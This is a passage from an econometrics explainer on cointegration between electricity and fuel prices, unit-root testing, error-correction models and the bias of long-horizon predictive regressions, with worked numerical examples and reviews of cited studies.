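In the two-variable simulations, an R² close to 1 was a fair sign that the bias was small. Banerjee and colleagues stress that this no longer holds with several predictors. A regression of power on gas, coal, oil and carbon can have a very high R² while individual fuel coefficients are far from their true values.

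### Johansen's system method

With several fuels, more than one combination of prices may be stationary. Gas and coal prices might be cointegrated with each other as well as with power prices, and the two-step method would then return a mixture of the two relations.

Søren Johansen's method, published in 1988, estimates all the cointegrating relations together. It models the change in every series as a function of the previous levels of all the series, and the coefficients on those levels form a square matrix. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent combinations of levels that influence the changes. With power, gas, coal, oil and carbon prices, the rank can range from 0 to 5. If it is 0, the levels do not matter and a model in changes is correct. A rank from 1 to 4 is the number of cointegrating relations, and a rank of 5 means that all the series are stationary.

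### Evidence from power and fuel prices

Most of the direct evidence on power and fuel prices concerns gas and predates the energy crisis. Furió and Población (2018), in *Electricity and natural gas prices sharing the long-term trend*, summarise several earlier studies. Emery and Liu (2002) found that electricity and gas futures were cointegrated. Bosco and colleagues (2010) found strong evidence that power prices in European markets shared long-term movements with the gas price at Zeebrugge in Belgium. Mjelde and Bessler (2009) studied US power prices together with gas, oil, coal and uranium, and found that peak power prices react to gas-price shocks, which is consistent with a long-run link with gas but doesn't establish one.

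Furió and Población used weekly forward prices for Spanish power and British gas from October 2008 to July 2017, with contracts from one month to one year ahead. They compared two models rather than running a residual test. Both models split the logarithm of each price into a random-walk trend, a short-term deviation and a seasonal pattern, but one gave power and gas separate trends and the other gave them a single shared trend. The shared-trend model had four fewer parameters and fitted much better, with a log-likelihood (a measure of fit, where higher is better) of 15,172 compared with 12,355.

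The size of that improvement is a reason for caution. Apart from an added constant, the shared-trend model looks like a special case of the two-trend model, and a special case cannot fit better than the general model if the software has found the best fit for both. The software may have stopped searching too early when fitting the two-trend model. The paper also lists identical prediction errors for power and gas at all six maturities, which looks like a copying mistake. Spanish power and British gas prices probably moved together over these years, as the paper's chart suggests, but the model comparison is weaker evidence of this than it appears.

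The estimated speed of adjustment is even less certain. In the shared-trend model, power's short-term deviation fades at a rate of 0.41 a year, which gives a half-life of about 1.7 years. The half-life is 25 days in the paper's model of power alone and almost six years in the joint model with two trends. Three years of daily data are ample for estimating the speed if it is near 5% a day. But if the half-life is 1.7 years, those three years cover less than two half-lives, and cointegrated prices would be hard to tell from unrelated ones.

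Any fixed relation was less likely to hold during the crisis years. Ravazzolo, Rossini and Viselli (2025), in *Modeling European Electricity Market Integration during turbulent times*, estimated how gas, coal, carbon and renewables affected hourly power prices in nine European countries from January 2019 to October 2023. They did not test for cointegration, but the coefficients on gas and renewables changed substantially in Denmark, France, Germany and Italy after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

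The "Iberian exception" of 2022 broke the link directly in Spain and Portugal by capping the gas price that fed into power prices. If a cap holds the example plant's gas cost at 50 EUR/MWh while the market price is 150 EUR/MWh, the old relation overstates the power price by 200 EUR/MWh. Some of the evidence for a shared trend had come from Spain only a few years earlier.

### Why the relation breaks

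The relation can also break without a change in policy. Add to the one-plant market a coal plant of the same size with an efficiency of 0.4, and use the emission factor of 0.3 tonnes per MWh of coal from Ghelasi and Ziel. With coal at 15 EUR per MWh of fuel and CO2 at 70 EUR per tonne, its running cost is

15/0.4 + 70 × 0.3/0.4 = 37.5 + 52.5 = 90 EUR/MWh

Suppose demand requires only one of the two plants. When gas costs less than 31 EUR, the gas plant runs and the gas coefficient is 2. Above 31 EUR, the coal plant runs instead, the power price stays at 90 EUR, and the coefficient is zero. With gas at 100 EUR, a relation estimated before the switch would imply a power price of 228 EUR. On days when demand requires both plants, the more expensive one sets the price, so the coefficient is zero below 31 EUR and 2 above it.

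The merit order is also curved. The plants towards its expensive end are older and burn more fuel per MWh of electricity, so the gas coefficient might be 2 on a mild day and 3 on a cold, windless one. A single cointegrating relation averages over these conditions, and the average changes with how often each occurs.

New wind and solar farms change the relation more gradually, by reducing the share of hours in which gas plants set the price. If that share falls from 40% to 30%, the average gas coefficient in the earlier rough check falls from 0.8 to 0.6. With gas at 100 EUR, gas then contributes 60 EUR to the average power price instead of 80 EUR.

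After such a shift, an error-correction model keeps forecasting a return to the old equilibrium, as Castle and Hendry point out. Suppose the true level has fallen by 20 EUR and the power price has already settled there. A model with g = 0.05 treats the price as 20 EUR too low and forecasts a rise of 1 EUR tomorrow and almost 16 EUR over 30 days. It repeats the error each day until someone re-estimates the relation. A model in changes misses the shift when it happens but forecasts no rise afterwards. Error correction therefore has an advantage over differencing only when the equilibrium stays in place.

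### Twenty-four hourly prices

Ghelasi and Ziel accept that power and fuel prices may be cointegrated at short horizons, but chose not to use an error-correction model for Germany. They expect fuel switching and the curved merit order to make the relation complicated and changeable, and doubt any equilibrium exists over long horizons. The standard theory and tests also do not cover their 24 separate hourly models with external predictors.

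The objection that the model is too large is strong against Johansen's method. Twenty-four hourly prices and four fuel and carbon prices make 28 series, so the matrix of level coefficients has 784 entries before the model includes any past changes. The objection is much weaker against a separate error-correction equation for each hour that takes fuel prices as given.

In fact, Ghelasi and Ziel's day-ahead regression already contains the ingredients of such an equation, because it includes both today's power price and today's fuel prices. Consider a simplified version:

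Power(t+1) = 0.95 × Power(t) + 0.1 × Gas(t) + 0.02 × CO2(t)

Subtracting Power(t) from both sides gives

Change in Power(t+1) = −0.05 × [Power(t) − 2 × Gas(t) − 0.4 × CO2(t)]

This is an error-correction model in which 5% of the gap closes each day. A forecaster who fits the first equation is also using the second, even if no one has tested for cointegration.

Ghelasi and Ziel's day-ahead results suggest that the level terms are useful. In every year from 2018 to 2024, the regression with fuel prices had an RMSE 2% to 9% lower in levels than in changes. Without fuel prices, the RMSE was lower in levels in only four of the seven years. One would expect this if power prices are drawn towards a level that moves with fuel costs, but the evidence is indirect and concerns a horizon of one day.

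## How today's fuel price loses value for distant forecasts

Even if a forecaster knew the exact relationship between fuel and power prices and had nothing to estimate, today's fuel price would explain less of the power price at longer horizons, because fuel prices keep changing until the delivery day. How much today's price helps a distant forecast depends on whether fuel prices follow a random walk or slowly return to a mean, and a few years of data are rarely enough to tell which.

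### When fuel is a random walk

Suppose that the power price is b × Fuel plus noise. Fuel follows a random walk whose daily shocks have standard deviation s. The noise stands for the weather and is independent from one day to the next. The power price h days ahead is then

Power(t+h) = b × Fuel(t) + b × (sum of the next h fuel shocks) + noise(t+h)

The forecaster knows only the first term today. The other two terms average zero and are unrelated to today's fuel price, so the best forecast is b × Fuel(t). The best coefficient in a lagged regression is therefore b at every horizon and does not shrink towards zero as the delivery day gets more distant. If gas has risen by 10 EUR, the expected gas price a year from now has also risen by 10 EUR.

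Because the fuel shocks are independent, their variances add up:

Error variance = b² × s² × h + noise variance

With b = 2 and standard deviations of 1 EUR for daily fuel shocks and 10 EUR for noise, the error variance is 4h + 100. The table compares this forecast with the average power price over the past 1,095 days, the length of Ghelasi and Ziel's estimation window. The latest value of a random walk differs from the average of its last T values by a mean squared distance of about s²T/3, or 365 here. This distance, multiplied by b², adds 1,460 to the error variance of the average.

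| Days ahead | RMSE, 2 × today's fuel price | RMSE, three-year average | Reduction in error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 39.5 | 93% |
| 30 | 14.8 | 41.0 | 87% |
| 180 | 28.6 | 47.7 | 64% |
| 360 | 39.2 | 54.8 | 49% |

Using today's fuel price reduces the error variance by 1,460 at every horizon, but the total variance grows with the horizon, so the percentage reduction falls. A year ahead, it still halves the error variance. If fuel prices are exact random walks and the forecaster knows b, today's fuel price gives a better forecast than a long average at every horizon.

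### Slow mean reversion and the half-life

Now suppose that fuel prices are stationary, with a long-run mean m, and that a fraction φ of each day's deviation carries over to the next day. The best forecast of the fuel price is

m + φ^h × [Fuel(t) − m]

The best coefficient on today's fuel price is now b × φ^h, which shrinks as the horizon h grows. If the half-life, the time after which half of a deviation remains, is 180 days, then φ = 0.996.

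Let V be the variance of the fuel price around its mean. Three forecasts of fuel have these error variances:

- Long-run mean: V
- Best forecast: V × (1 − φ^2h)
- No-change forecast: 2V × (1 − φ^h)

The no-change forecast has the same error from future shocks as the best forecast, plus an error from carrying forward the whole of today's deviation when only the fraction φ^h will last. It is better than the known mean when 2 × (1 − φ^h) is below 1, which means φ^h must be above one half. This is true at horizons shorter than the half-life, and at longer horizons the known mean is better.

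The table sets the error variance of the mean to 100 and uses a half-life of 180 days.

| Days ahead | Best weight on today's deviation | Best forecast | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.89 | 21 | 22 |
| 90 | 0.71 | 50 | 59 |
| 180 | 0.50 | 75 | 100 |
| 360 | 0.25 | 94 | 150 |
| 720 | 0.06 | 100 | 188 |

At 360 days, the best possible use of today's fuel price cuts the error variance by only 6% relative to forecasting the mean, while the no-change forecast raises it by 50%. At very long horizons, the no-change forecast's error variance approaches twice that of the mean forecast, because today's price and the distant one are almost unrelated and the variance of their difference is nearly the sum of their variances. *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models* (Diebold and Kilian, 1997) reports the same doubling in simulations that wrongly impose a unit root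 on a stationary series.

Weather noise in the power price shrinks these percentages but doesn't move the crossover. With b = 2 and the same shocks and noise as before, the RMSE at 360 days is 24.3 EUR for the best forecast, 24.9 for the mean and 29.7 for 2 × today's fuel price. If the forecaster has to estimate the mean and uses a three-year average, the crossover moves from 180 days to about 230.

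Beyond six months, the German regressions on lagged fuel prices forecast worse than the weekday average. Mean reversion alone cannot explain this, because with plenty of data a lagged regression would estimate the smaller coefficient b × φ^h and keep its 6% advantage. But noise in the estimated coefficient can easily erase an advantage that small. If the fuel price followed an exact random walk, the potential advantage would be far larger, and it would take much more noise to erase it.

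Simulations with estimated models confirm the pattern. *Forecasting unstable processes* (2006) generated 1,000 series of 400 observations each and forecast them up to 60 steps ahead, with and without an imposed unit root. Imposing a unit root reduced the RMSE at 60 steps by 3% when the series had one, but raised it by 10% when φ was 0.99 and by 46% when φ was 0.95. One step ahead, the effect was below 1% in all three cases, so a model's success at forecasting tomorrow's price is almost no evidence of whether it should contain a unit root.

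The same paper tried both approaches on quarterly data from Taiwan. At 20 quarters ahead, imposing a unit root cut the RMSE by more than 30% for the exchange rate but raised it by 42% for wholesale prices, though each figure comes from only about 20 overlapping forecasts. Fuel futures are traded, like the exchange rate, which is some reason to expect their prices to behave like random walks.

### Does cointegration help at long horizons?

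Cointegrated series cannot drift apart permanently, so it seems natural that cointegration should help most with distant forecasts. Engle and Yoo (1987), in *Forecasting and testing in co-integrated systems*, appeared to confirm this. They simulated cointegrated series and found that an error-correction model gave better forecasts at long horizons than a vector autoregression (VAR) in levels. A VAR regresses each series on past values of all the series, and in levels it does not impose unit roots. By 1995 this was the consensus, and James Stock wrote that imposing cointegration "can produce substantial improvements in forecasts over long horizons".

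*Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1996) quotes Stock's remark and points out a problem with it. An error-correction model gets its advantage from today's gap between the series. But the expected gap a year from now is zero whatever the gap is today, so today's gap should help forecast next week's price but hardly help with next year's.

They worked this out for a pair of series that matches the fuel and power example, a random walk and a multiple of it plus noise. One forecaster knows the relation between the two series and uses b × Fuel(t). The other forecasts power from its own past alone, with the best model for that purpose. The second forecaster's error variance is larger by

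(1 + θ) × noise variance

where θ is a number between −1 and 0 that depends on the relative size of the fuel shocks and the noise. The horizon h does not appear in this expression, so the cost of ignoring fuel is the same for tomorrow as for next year.

In the example, θ is −0.82, and the mean squared error is 4h + 100 with the fuel price and 18 higher with past power prices alone. The best forecast from past power prices is a weighted average that gives today's price a weight of 0.18 and each earlier day 0.82 times the weight of the day after it. The table also includes the no-change forecast of the power price, which has an error 100 higher than the fuel-price forecast because it carries today's weather noise into the future.

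| Days ahead | RMSE, 2 × today's fuel price | RMSE, weighted average of past power prices | RMSE, no-change forecast of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 11.0 | 14.3 |
| 30 | 14.8 | 15.4 | 17.9 |
| 180 | 28.6 | 28.9 | 30.3 |
| 360 | 39.2 | 39.5 | 40.5 |

A year ahead, today's fuel price lowers the RMSE only from 39.5 to 39.2 EUR. Recent power prices already reflect the cost of fuel, and averaging them removes most of the effect of weather. The large advantage over the three-year average came from knowing the current price level, which recent power prices also reveal. So even with an exact unit root and a known coefficient, fuel prices add almost nothing to a good long-horizon forecast from recent power prices. Real weather effects can last for weeks, which makes them harder to average out. This would increase the extra error from ignoring fuel, but Christoffersen and Diebold prove for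 cointegrated systems in general that this extra error stops growing at long horizons while the total error keeps growing.

### Unit roots or cointegration

If cointegration adds so little, Engle and Yoo's result needs another explanation. Their error-correction model imposed both unit roots and cointegration, while the VAR in levels imposed neither. *Forecasting in cointegrated systems* (Clements and Hendry, 1995) examined both restrictions in levels, changes and cointegrated combinations. According to a summary in *Long-run forecasting in multicointegrated systems* (Siliverstovs, Engsted and Haldrup, 2002), that study included a VAR in changes, which imposes unit roots but ignores cointegration. For forecasts of changes in the series, the error-correction model beat this VAR only at the shortest horizons.

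Christoffersen and Diebold then ran the comparison for forecasts of levels, with 4,000 simulated samples of 100 observations. The VAR in levels fell further behind the error-correction model as the horizon grew, as Engle and Yoo had found. But the VAR in changes did as well as the error-correction model at long horizons. The benefit that Engle and Yoo had credited to cointegration therefore came from imposing the unit roots.

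A VAR in levels does badly because least squares tends to underestimate φ in small samples when the true value is 1. An estimate of 0.95 makes little difference to the next period's forecast. But the forecast moves 40% of the way back to the series' estimated mean after 10 periods and 92% after 50, although a random walk has no mean to return to.

Larger systems gave similar results. Christoffersen and Diebold cite published simulations of four series with two unit roots and two cointegrating relations. Imposing one unit root too many did no harm at any horizon, and imposing two too many, which amounts to differencing every series, did no harm at long horizons. They also cite *Forecasting vector autoregressions* (1990), in which Brandner and Kunst advise forecasters in doubt to impose too many unit roots rather than too few.

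That advice is compatible with *Forecasting unstable processes*, even though an unnecessary unit root was the damaging mistake there, because the forecast errors in the two cases have different components. In a cointegrated system, an extra unit root treats a temporary gap as permanent. In the power example this is the no-change forecast, which doubles the noise variance from 100 to 200, but at 360 days the fuel shocks add another 1,440, so the difference is relatively small. A single stationary series has no such growing component, so the unnecessary unit root doubles the whole error variance. Brandner and Kunst's advice is therefore sound for the gap between power and fuel if fuel has a unit root, but it does not cover the mistake of treating fuel as a random walk when it is not one.

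### The choice of error measure

The conclusion that cointegration adds little also depends on how one scores the forecasts. Suppose forecaster A is 10 EUR too high on power and 5 EUR too high on gas, while forecaster B is 6 EUR too high on power and 3 EUR too low on gas. B is closer on both prices. But the owner of the example gas plant earns the power price minus the carbon cost and twice the gas price. A's errors cancel in this margin, while B's add up to 12 EUR.

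Clements and Hendry (1993) pointed out in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors* that one method can beat another when they are compared in levels but lose to it in changes or cointegrated combinations, even though these are only different ways of writing the same model. Hendry had criticised such comparisons in a paper written in 1991 and published in 2026 as *Looking Back to 1991 Economic Forecasting*.

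Standard measures add up the squared errors in each series, without accounting for whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. Christoffersen and Diebold proposed a measure that adds the squared error in the gap between the series to the squared error in the one-period change of the series that drives the trend. Neither part grows without limit, so neither hides the advantage of using cointegration. In their example, where b is 1 and the shocks and the noise have equal variances, the two measures give very different results. The figures show how much larger the mean squared error is when the forecaster ignores cointegration.

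| Steps ahead | Standard measure | Their alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 31% |
| 10 | 3% | 31% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 31% |

In the fuel and power example, forecasts that ignore the relation are 18% worse by the alternative measure at every horizon. The error in the plant owner's margin forecast has a standard deviation of 10.0 EUR if the forecast uses the relation and 10.9 EUR if it doesn't, whether delivery is tomorrow or next year.

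Siliverstovs and colleagues extended the argument to series that have a second long-run link through an accumulated stock. For example, production and sales may move together, while the difference between them builds up as inventories that firms keep in proportion to sales. When the error measure also includes this link between stocks and flows, the full model's advantage grows with the horizon.

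A forecaster who only needs the power price has little reason to use these alternative measures. Most studies of power prices score each price separately by RMSE, so cointegration with fuel should not improve their long-horizon results much, even where it exists. The alternatives suit a utility planning how much gas to buy and how much power to sell, because its profit depends on the two forecasts together.

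All of this assumes that the forecaster knows b and that the relation holds. In their simulations, Christoffersen and Diebold estimated the other parameters but treated the cointegrating coefficient as known. That is reasonable for consumption and income but optimistic for power and gas.

A shift in the relation does more damage, because an error-correction model keeps forecasting a return to the old equilibrium. *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models* (Hendry, 2004) illustrates this with an example based on UK money demand, where the error starts at 5% of the money stock and grows to 50% at long horizons. In the power example, a permanent fall of 20 EUR in power prices relative to fuel would add 400 to the mean squared error of the forecast from fuel prices, far more than the 18 by which the relation reduces it. The weighted average of past power prices would adapt by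 itself, absorbing all but 2.7 EUR of the shift in ten days. Hendry suggests differencing the error-correction model to remove its fixed equilibrium level, although this makes the forecasts noisier.

### Testing for a unit root first

For distant forecasts, then, the decision about unit roots matters more than the decision about cointegration. An obvious approach is to run a Dickey–Fuller test and use levels if it rejects a unit root and changes if it does not. The test has difficulty rejecting a unit root when φ is slightly below 1, but Diebold and Kilian argued that this need not be a problem for a forecaster, who wants the model with the smaller errors even if it is not the true one.

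They simulated series with φ from 0.5 to 1 around a linear trend, with 25 to 1,000 observations and horizons of up to 100 periods. They compared always using levels, always using changes, and choosing between the two with the test. Testing was at least as good as always using changes for almost all sample sizes and horizons. When φ is close to 1, the test usually fails to reject a unit root, so both strategies use changes. When φ is well below 1, the test rejects, and forecasting in levels avoids the doubling of the error variance.

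The comparison with always using levels was closer. In small samples, models in changes often forecast better even when φ was below 1, because wrongly imposing a unit root did less harm than underestimating φ. Models in levels also sometimes produced estimates of φ above 1, which imply explosive growth and absurd distant forecasts. In large samples both problems shrank, and models in levels forecast better unless φ was very close to 1.

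For daily data, Diebold and Kilian ran separate simulations with 360 to 720 observations and horizons of up to 90 days, using a trend based on the Dow Jones share index.

| True φ | Half-life in days | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Testing |
| 0.99 | 69 | Testing below 600 observations, levels by a small margin above that at long horizons |
| 0.97 | 23 | Levels |
| 0.9 | 7 | Levels by a small margin in smaller samples, otherwise no difference |
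| 0.5 | 1 | No difference |

They recommend testing daily data only if φ is probably 0.99 or higher. Following this advice already requires some knowledge of φ, but they note that estimates from daily economic data are usually well above 0.99 and, if anything, tend to be too low.

Fuel prices probably meet this condition, but a forecast for next year goes well beyond what Diebold and Kilian simulated. Their longest daily horizon was 90 days, and they tried no value of φ between 0.99 and 1. With a half-life of 180 days, φ is 0.996, and a three-year window contains only about six half-lives. The test would seldom reject a unit root in such a sample. Wrongly assuming a unit root would raise the error variance at 90 days only from 50 to 59 on the earlier scale, but at 360 days, where fuel prices stop helping, it would raise it from 94 to 150.

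Stock (1996), in *VAR, Error Correction and Pretest Forecasts at Long Horizons*, was more pessimistic about testing. He considered forecasts about four years ahead from 20 to 40 years of data, so the horizon was 10% to 20% of the sample. He warned that even efficient tests might leave large errors when φ is at or near 1. Diebold and Kilian attribute their more favourable results to the trend in their simulated series, which worsens the underestimation of φ and makes models in levels less attractive. Fuel prices have no obvious steady trend, so Stock's setting is probably closer. A 360-day forecast from 1,095 days of data is harder still, because the horizon is 33% of the sample.

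Much longer samples may not settle the question either. In *Challenges of Trending Time Series Econometrics*, Phillips estimated the persistence of yields on long-term British securities using data from 1720 to 2002. On his scale, a value of 1 is a unit root and anything below 1 means shocks eventually fade. The estimate stayed near 0.85 for much of the period, but the confidence interval always included 1.

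A forecaster who cannot tell which case applies can mix the two forecasts. The table shows the RMSE at 360 days in the running example. The last column is for an equal mix of 2 × today's fuel price and the three-year average of power prices.

| Behaviour of fuel prices | 2 × today's fuel price | Three-year average | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 39.2 | 54.8 | 43.6 |
| Half-life of 180 days | 29.7 | 27.4 | 26.4 |

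The mix gives today's fuel price a coefficient of 1 instead of 2. If the fuel price follows a random walk, this adds 4.4 EUR to the error of the best forecast, whereas relying on the average alone adds 15.6 EUR. If the price returns to its mean with a half-life of 180 days, the mix is more accurate than either of the forecasts it combines, because the three-year average is a noisy estimate of the long-run mean. In *Generalised Forecast Averaging in Autoregressions with a Near Unit Root*, Kejriwal and Yu develop a more refined version for highly persistent series, in which the data determine the weights.

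## What goes wrong in estimation when the horizon is long relative to the data

If fuel prices follow a random walk and the forecaster knows that the true coefficient is 2, using today's fuel price halves the error variance of a year-ahead forecast compared with using a three-year average. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the coefficient from the same three years of prices. This is easy at a horizon of one day, but at a horizon of a year the estimate is so noisy that the forecast can be worse than the average, even though fuel costs drive the power price.

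### Overlapping errors

The lagged regression uses only today's fuel price, so its error is the sum of the next h fuel shocks, each multiplied by the true coefficient b, plus the weather noise. Fuel shocks are permanent, so each one enters the errors of h consecutive rows. At a horizon of 360 days, forecasts made one day apart share 359 of their 360 shocks. Ignoring the weather noise, errors from forecasts made k days apart have a correlation of 1 − k/h, which reaches zero when k equals h. For h = 360, the correlation is 0.997 after one day, 0.75 after 90 days and 0.5 after 180.

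A window of 1,095 rows therefore contains far fewer than 1,095 independent errors. At a 360-day horizon, it covers only about three non-overlapping spans.

The errors also grow with the horizon, while the variation in the predictor stays the same. Over T days, a random walk's mean squared distance from its average is about s²T/6, where s is the standard deviation of the daily shocks. With s = 1 EUR and a window of 1,095 days, fuel is typically 13.5 EUR from its average, which corresponds to 27 EUR in the power price when b = 2. The table compares the error from later fuel shocks with this 27 EUR.

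| Days ahead | Separate spans in 1,095 days | Typical error from later fuel shocks, EUR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,095 | 2 |
| 30 | 36 | 11 |
| 90 | 12 | 19 |
| 180 | 6 | 27 |
| 360 | 3 | 38 |

At about six months, the error is as large as the variation that the regression needs to detect.

### Fixed and growing horizons

The counting argument that Phillips used for unrelated random walks also applies to this slope. The error in the estimated slope is again a ratio. Its denominator is the sum of squares of the fuel price, which is of order T². Its numerator is the sum of the products of the fuel price and the regression error. Each fuel shock appears in h rows, so this sum is of order b × h × T. The slope error is therefore of order b × h/T, and whether it shrinks as the sample grows depends on how fast the horizon grows.

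If the horizon h stays at 30 days while the sample size T increases, the slope error shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The regression error is stationary because it is a sum of 30 shocks plus noise, so the case resembles cointegration and the regression in levels is sound. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022) rely on a similar result in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, where they regress each economic series on its own values from h periods earlier. If the estimated coefficients failed to capture the unit root, the average squared residual would grow without limit as T increases, so least squares has to capture it in large samples.

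They also warn that a longer horizon makes the residuals more autocorrelated, which in small samples can create apparent common factors among unrelated series. In their simulations, a two-year horizon worked well with 50 years of data, and for shorter samples they recommend a horizon of one year or one month. Two years is 4% of 50 years, and 4% of a three-year window is about 44 days. A 360-day horizon takes up 33% of that window. This comparison is only a rough guide because they aimed to find common factors rather than to forecast prices.

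If h is always one third of T, the slope error stays the same size relative to b however long the sample, and the estimated slope converges to a random variable. The usual standard error keeps shrinking, so the t-statistic grows without limit, as in a spurious regression, although here the causal effect is real.

Econometricians assume that the horizon h grows with the sample size T because this gives better approximations for a real sample in which h is a large share of T, even though no forecaster lengthens the horizon whenever new data arrive. In the running example, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.06 at a horizon of 360 days, but the actual estimates vary far more than this implies.

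In the extreme case, the horizon h equals the window length T. The fuel prices used as predictors then come from one three-year period and the power prices from the next. The two periods share no fuel shocks, so once the regression removes the averages, it compares two independent random walks. This is exactly Yule's problem, even though fuel alone determines the trend in the power price in this market.

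### The pull towards zero

At shorter horizons the two periods partly overlap, and the slope is pulled only part of the way to zero. The size of the pull follows from a way of writing the slope as a sum over all pairs of rows:

slope = Σ(difference in fuel × difference in power) / Σ(difference in fuel)²

If two rows are d days apart, their fuel prices differ by the sum of d daily shocks. Their power prices differ by b times the sum of d fuel shocks starting h days later, plus noise. The two sets of shocks have d − h in common if d is larger than h, and none otherwise. The expected product of the fuel and power differences is therefore b × s² × (d − h) in the first case and zero in the second, while the expected squared fuel difference is always s² × d.

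A window of T rows contains T − d pairs that are d days apart. Adding up over all the pairs gives

expected covariance / expected variance = b × Σ(T − d)(d − h) / Σ(T − d)d

where the upper sum includes only distances greater than h. The upper sum is approximately (T − h)³/6 and the lower one T³/6, so the ratio is

b × (1 − h/T)³

With 1,095 rows and a horizon of 360 days, 55% of pairs share no fuel shock, and the ratio is 0.30b. The next table compares the ratio with b × φ^h, the best possible coefficient when fuel returns to its mean with a half-life of 180 days.

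| Days ahead | Ratio for a random walk, T = 1,095 | Best coefficient with a half-life of 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.92b | 0.89b |
| 90 | 0.77b | 0.71b |
| 180 | 0.58b | 0.50b |
| 360 | 0.30b | 0.25b |

The two columns are almost the same. With a three-year window, the fuel coefficient would shrink in much the same way as the horizon grows even if fuel were an exact random walk and the right weight were b at every horizon. A forecaster therefore can't conclude from this decline alone that fuel prices revert to a mean and that the regression has found the right weight.

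The estimated pull toward the mean arises because the regression has an intercept, so it measures each price against the window's average. A random walk has no long-run mean, but it does have an average within any window. Prices well above that average must be offset by prices below it elsewhere in the window, which looks like mean reversion. Least squares underestimates the autoregressive coefficient φ in small samples for the same reason.

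The ratio of the two expectations is a weighted average of the estimated slope, in which windows with large fuel-price movements count for more. *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions* (Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson, 2020) gives an approximation that suggests the unweighted average is lower. For a fuel price with φ close to 1, the formula gives a bias of about −4h/T, compared with −3h/T from the ratio when h is small. At 30 days, that means an average slope of 0.89b instead of 0.92b.

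Individual estimates can also fall far from either average. At a horizon of 360 days, the covariance divided by the expected variance has a mean of 0.30b and a standard deviation of about 0.7b. The slope has the same sign as the covariance, so negative fuel coefficients should be common in three-year windows even when the true effect is 2.

In the one-plant market, for example, the power price is always 2 × Gas + 28. Suppose the gas price jumps in a crisis and then falls back.

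| Year | Gas price | Power price | Gas price a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 88 | |
| 1 | 100 | 228 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 108 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 88 | 40 |

A regression of the power price on the gas price a year earlier has three observations. Its slope is exactly −1 and its intercept is 198, because power was most expensive a year after gas was cheap. With gas now at 30 EUR, the regression forecasts a power price of 168 EUR/MWh for year 4. The average of the last three power prices is 141 EUR/MWh. If gas stays at 30 EUR, the actual price will be 88 EUR/MWh, so the regression forecast will be 80 EUR too high and the average 53 EUR too high.

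Any slope between 0 and 4 would have beaten the average in this example. A slope that is too small still uses some of the information in today's gas price, so the pull towards zero is fairly harmless by itself. The regression does worse than the average because scatter in the estimates can give the slope the wrong sign or make it far too large.

Adding daily data to this table would give the regression about a thousand rows, but they would still cover only one rise and one fall. More years would help, but slowly. With ten years of prices, the ratio at 360 days is 0.73b. Reaching the 0.92b that three years give at a 30-day horizon would take 36 years of data, and the mix of power plants would almost certainly change over that time.

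### Stock returns

Financial economists ran into these problems when they tried to predict stock returns over several years. The return over h months is roughly the sum of h monthly returns, so returns that start in neighbouring months overlap, just as the fuel shocks do. The usual predictors, such as the dividend yield (dividends divided by the share price), are also highly persistent.

Regressions of this kind seemed to predict returns better at longer horizons. A standard textbook by Campbell, Lo and MacKinlay reported that they explained no more than 2% of the variation in monthly returns, but 14% of the variation in two-year returns and 26% in four-year returns. Many researchers concluded that returns were hard to predict from month to month but fairly predictable over several years.

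Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005; final version 2008) offered another explanation in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*. If an unusually high return happens to follow a high dividend yield, it raises the slope in the one-year regression. The same return enters several of the overlapping five-year returns, and the dividend yield was high in the neighbouring periods too. The chance association therefore appears again in the five-year regression, where it is several times as large.

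"The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability" examines regressions of stock returns on dividend yields, which have an annual autocorrelation of 0.953. It calculates that if returns are unpredictable, the estimated one-year and two-year slopes have a correlation of 0.988, and the one-year and five-year slopes have a correlation of 0.945. Regressions at five horizons therefore provide little more evidence than a single regression. The paper also compares the slopes estimated from US data for 1926 to 2004 with simulations in which dividend yields have no predictive power.

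| Horizon in years | Estimated slope | Multiple of the one-year slope | Average multiple with no predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 2.98 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 0.461 | 3.53 | 3.59 |
| 5 | 0.521 | 3.99 | 4.32 |

The rising slopes are therefore not evidence that returns become more predictable with the horizon, nor are they evidence against predictability, because a real short-horizon effect produces a similar pattern. When Boudoukh and colleagues tested all the horizons together, none of the standard predictors was significant at the 10% level in their simulated distributions, but two newer measures based on companies' payouts and share issues did predict returns.

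In 1989, Matthew Richardson and James Stock introduced the theory for horizons that are a fixed share of the sample. Their *Drawing Inferences From Statistics Based on Multi-Year Asset Returns* reports that this theory approximates the behaviour of multi-year statistics much better than conventional theory and leaves much less evidence of mean reversion in stock prices. Valkanov (2003), in *Long-horizon regressions*, extended the approach to regressions on other persistent variables. He found that the t-statistics do not converge to any fixed distribution, that R² is a poor measure of fit, and that in some cases the slope estimate does not converge to its true value. These results would help explain why long-horizon studies found significant results where short-horizon studies had found none.

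In the 2020 paper by Boudoukh and colleagues, the bias was up to 20% larger with overlapping returns than with only every h-th return, even though overlapping data provide h times as many rows. For a monthly predictor with φ = 0.99, the estimates from 600 months of data were about as widely scattered either way. The bias formula agreed well with simulations except in very small samples, such as 300 months with a 60-month horizon, which contain only five separate spans. A three-year window of power prices contains even fewer at a horizon of 360 days.

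### Exchange rates

Research on exchange rates followed a similar course. Mark (1995), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, regressed multi-period exchange-rate changes on the gap between the current rate and the value implied by economic fundamentals. This is closer to the fuel and power case, where the power price would be forecast from its gap to the level that fuel costs imply. Both the slopes and R² rose with the horizon. Mark knew of the small-sample problems and adjusted for them by simulating exchange rates that were unpredictable by construction.

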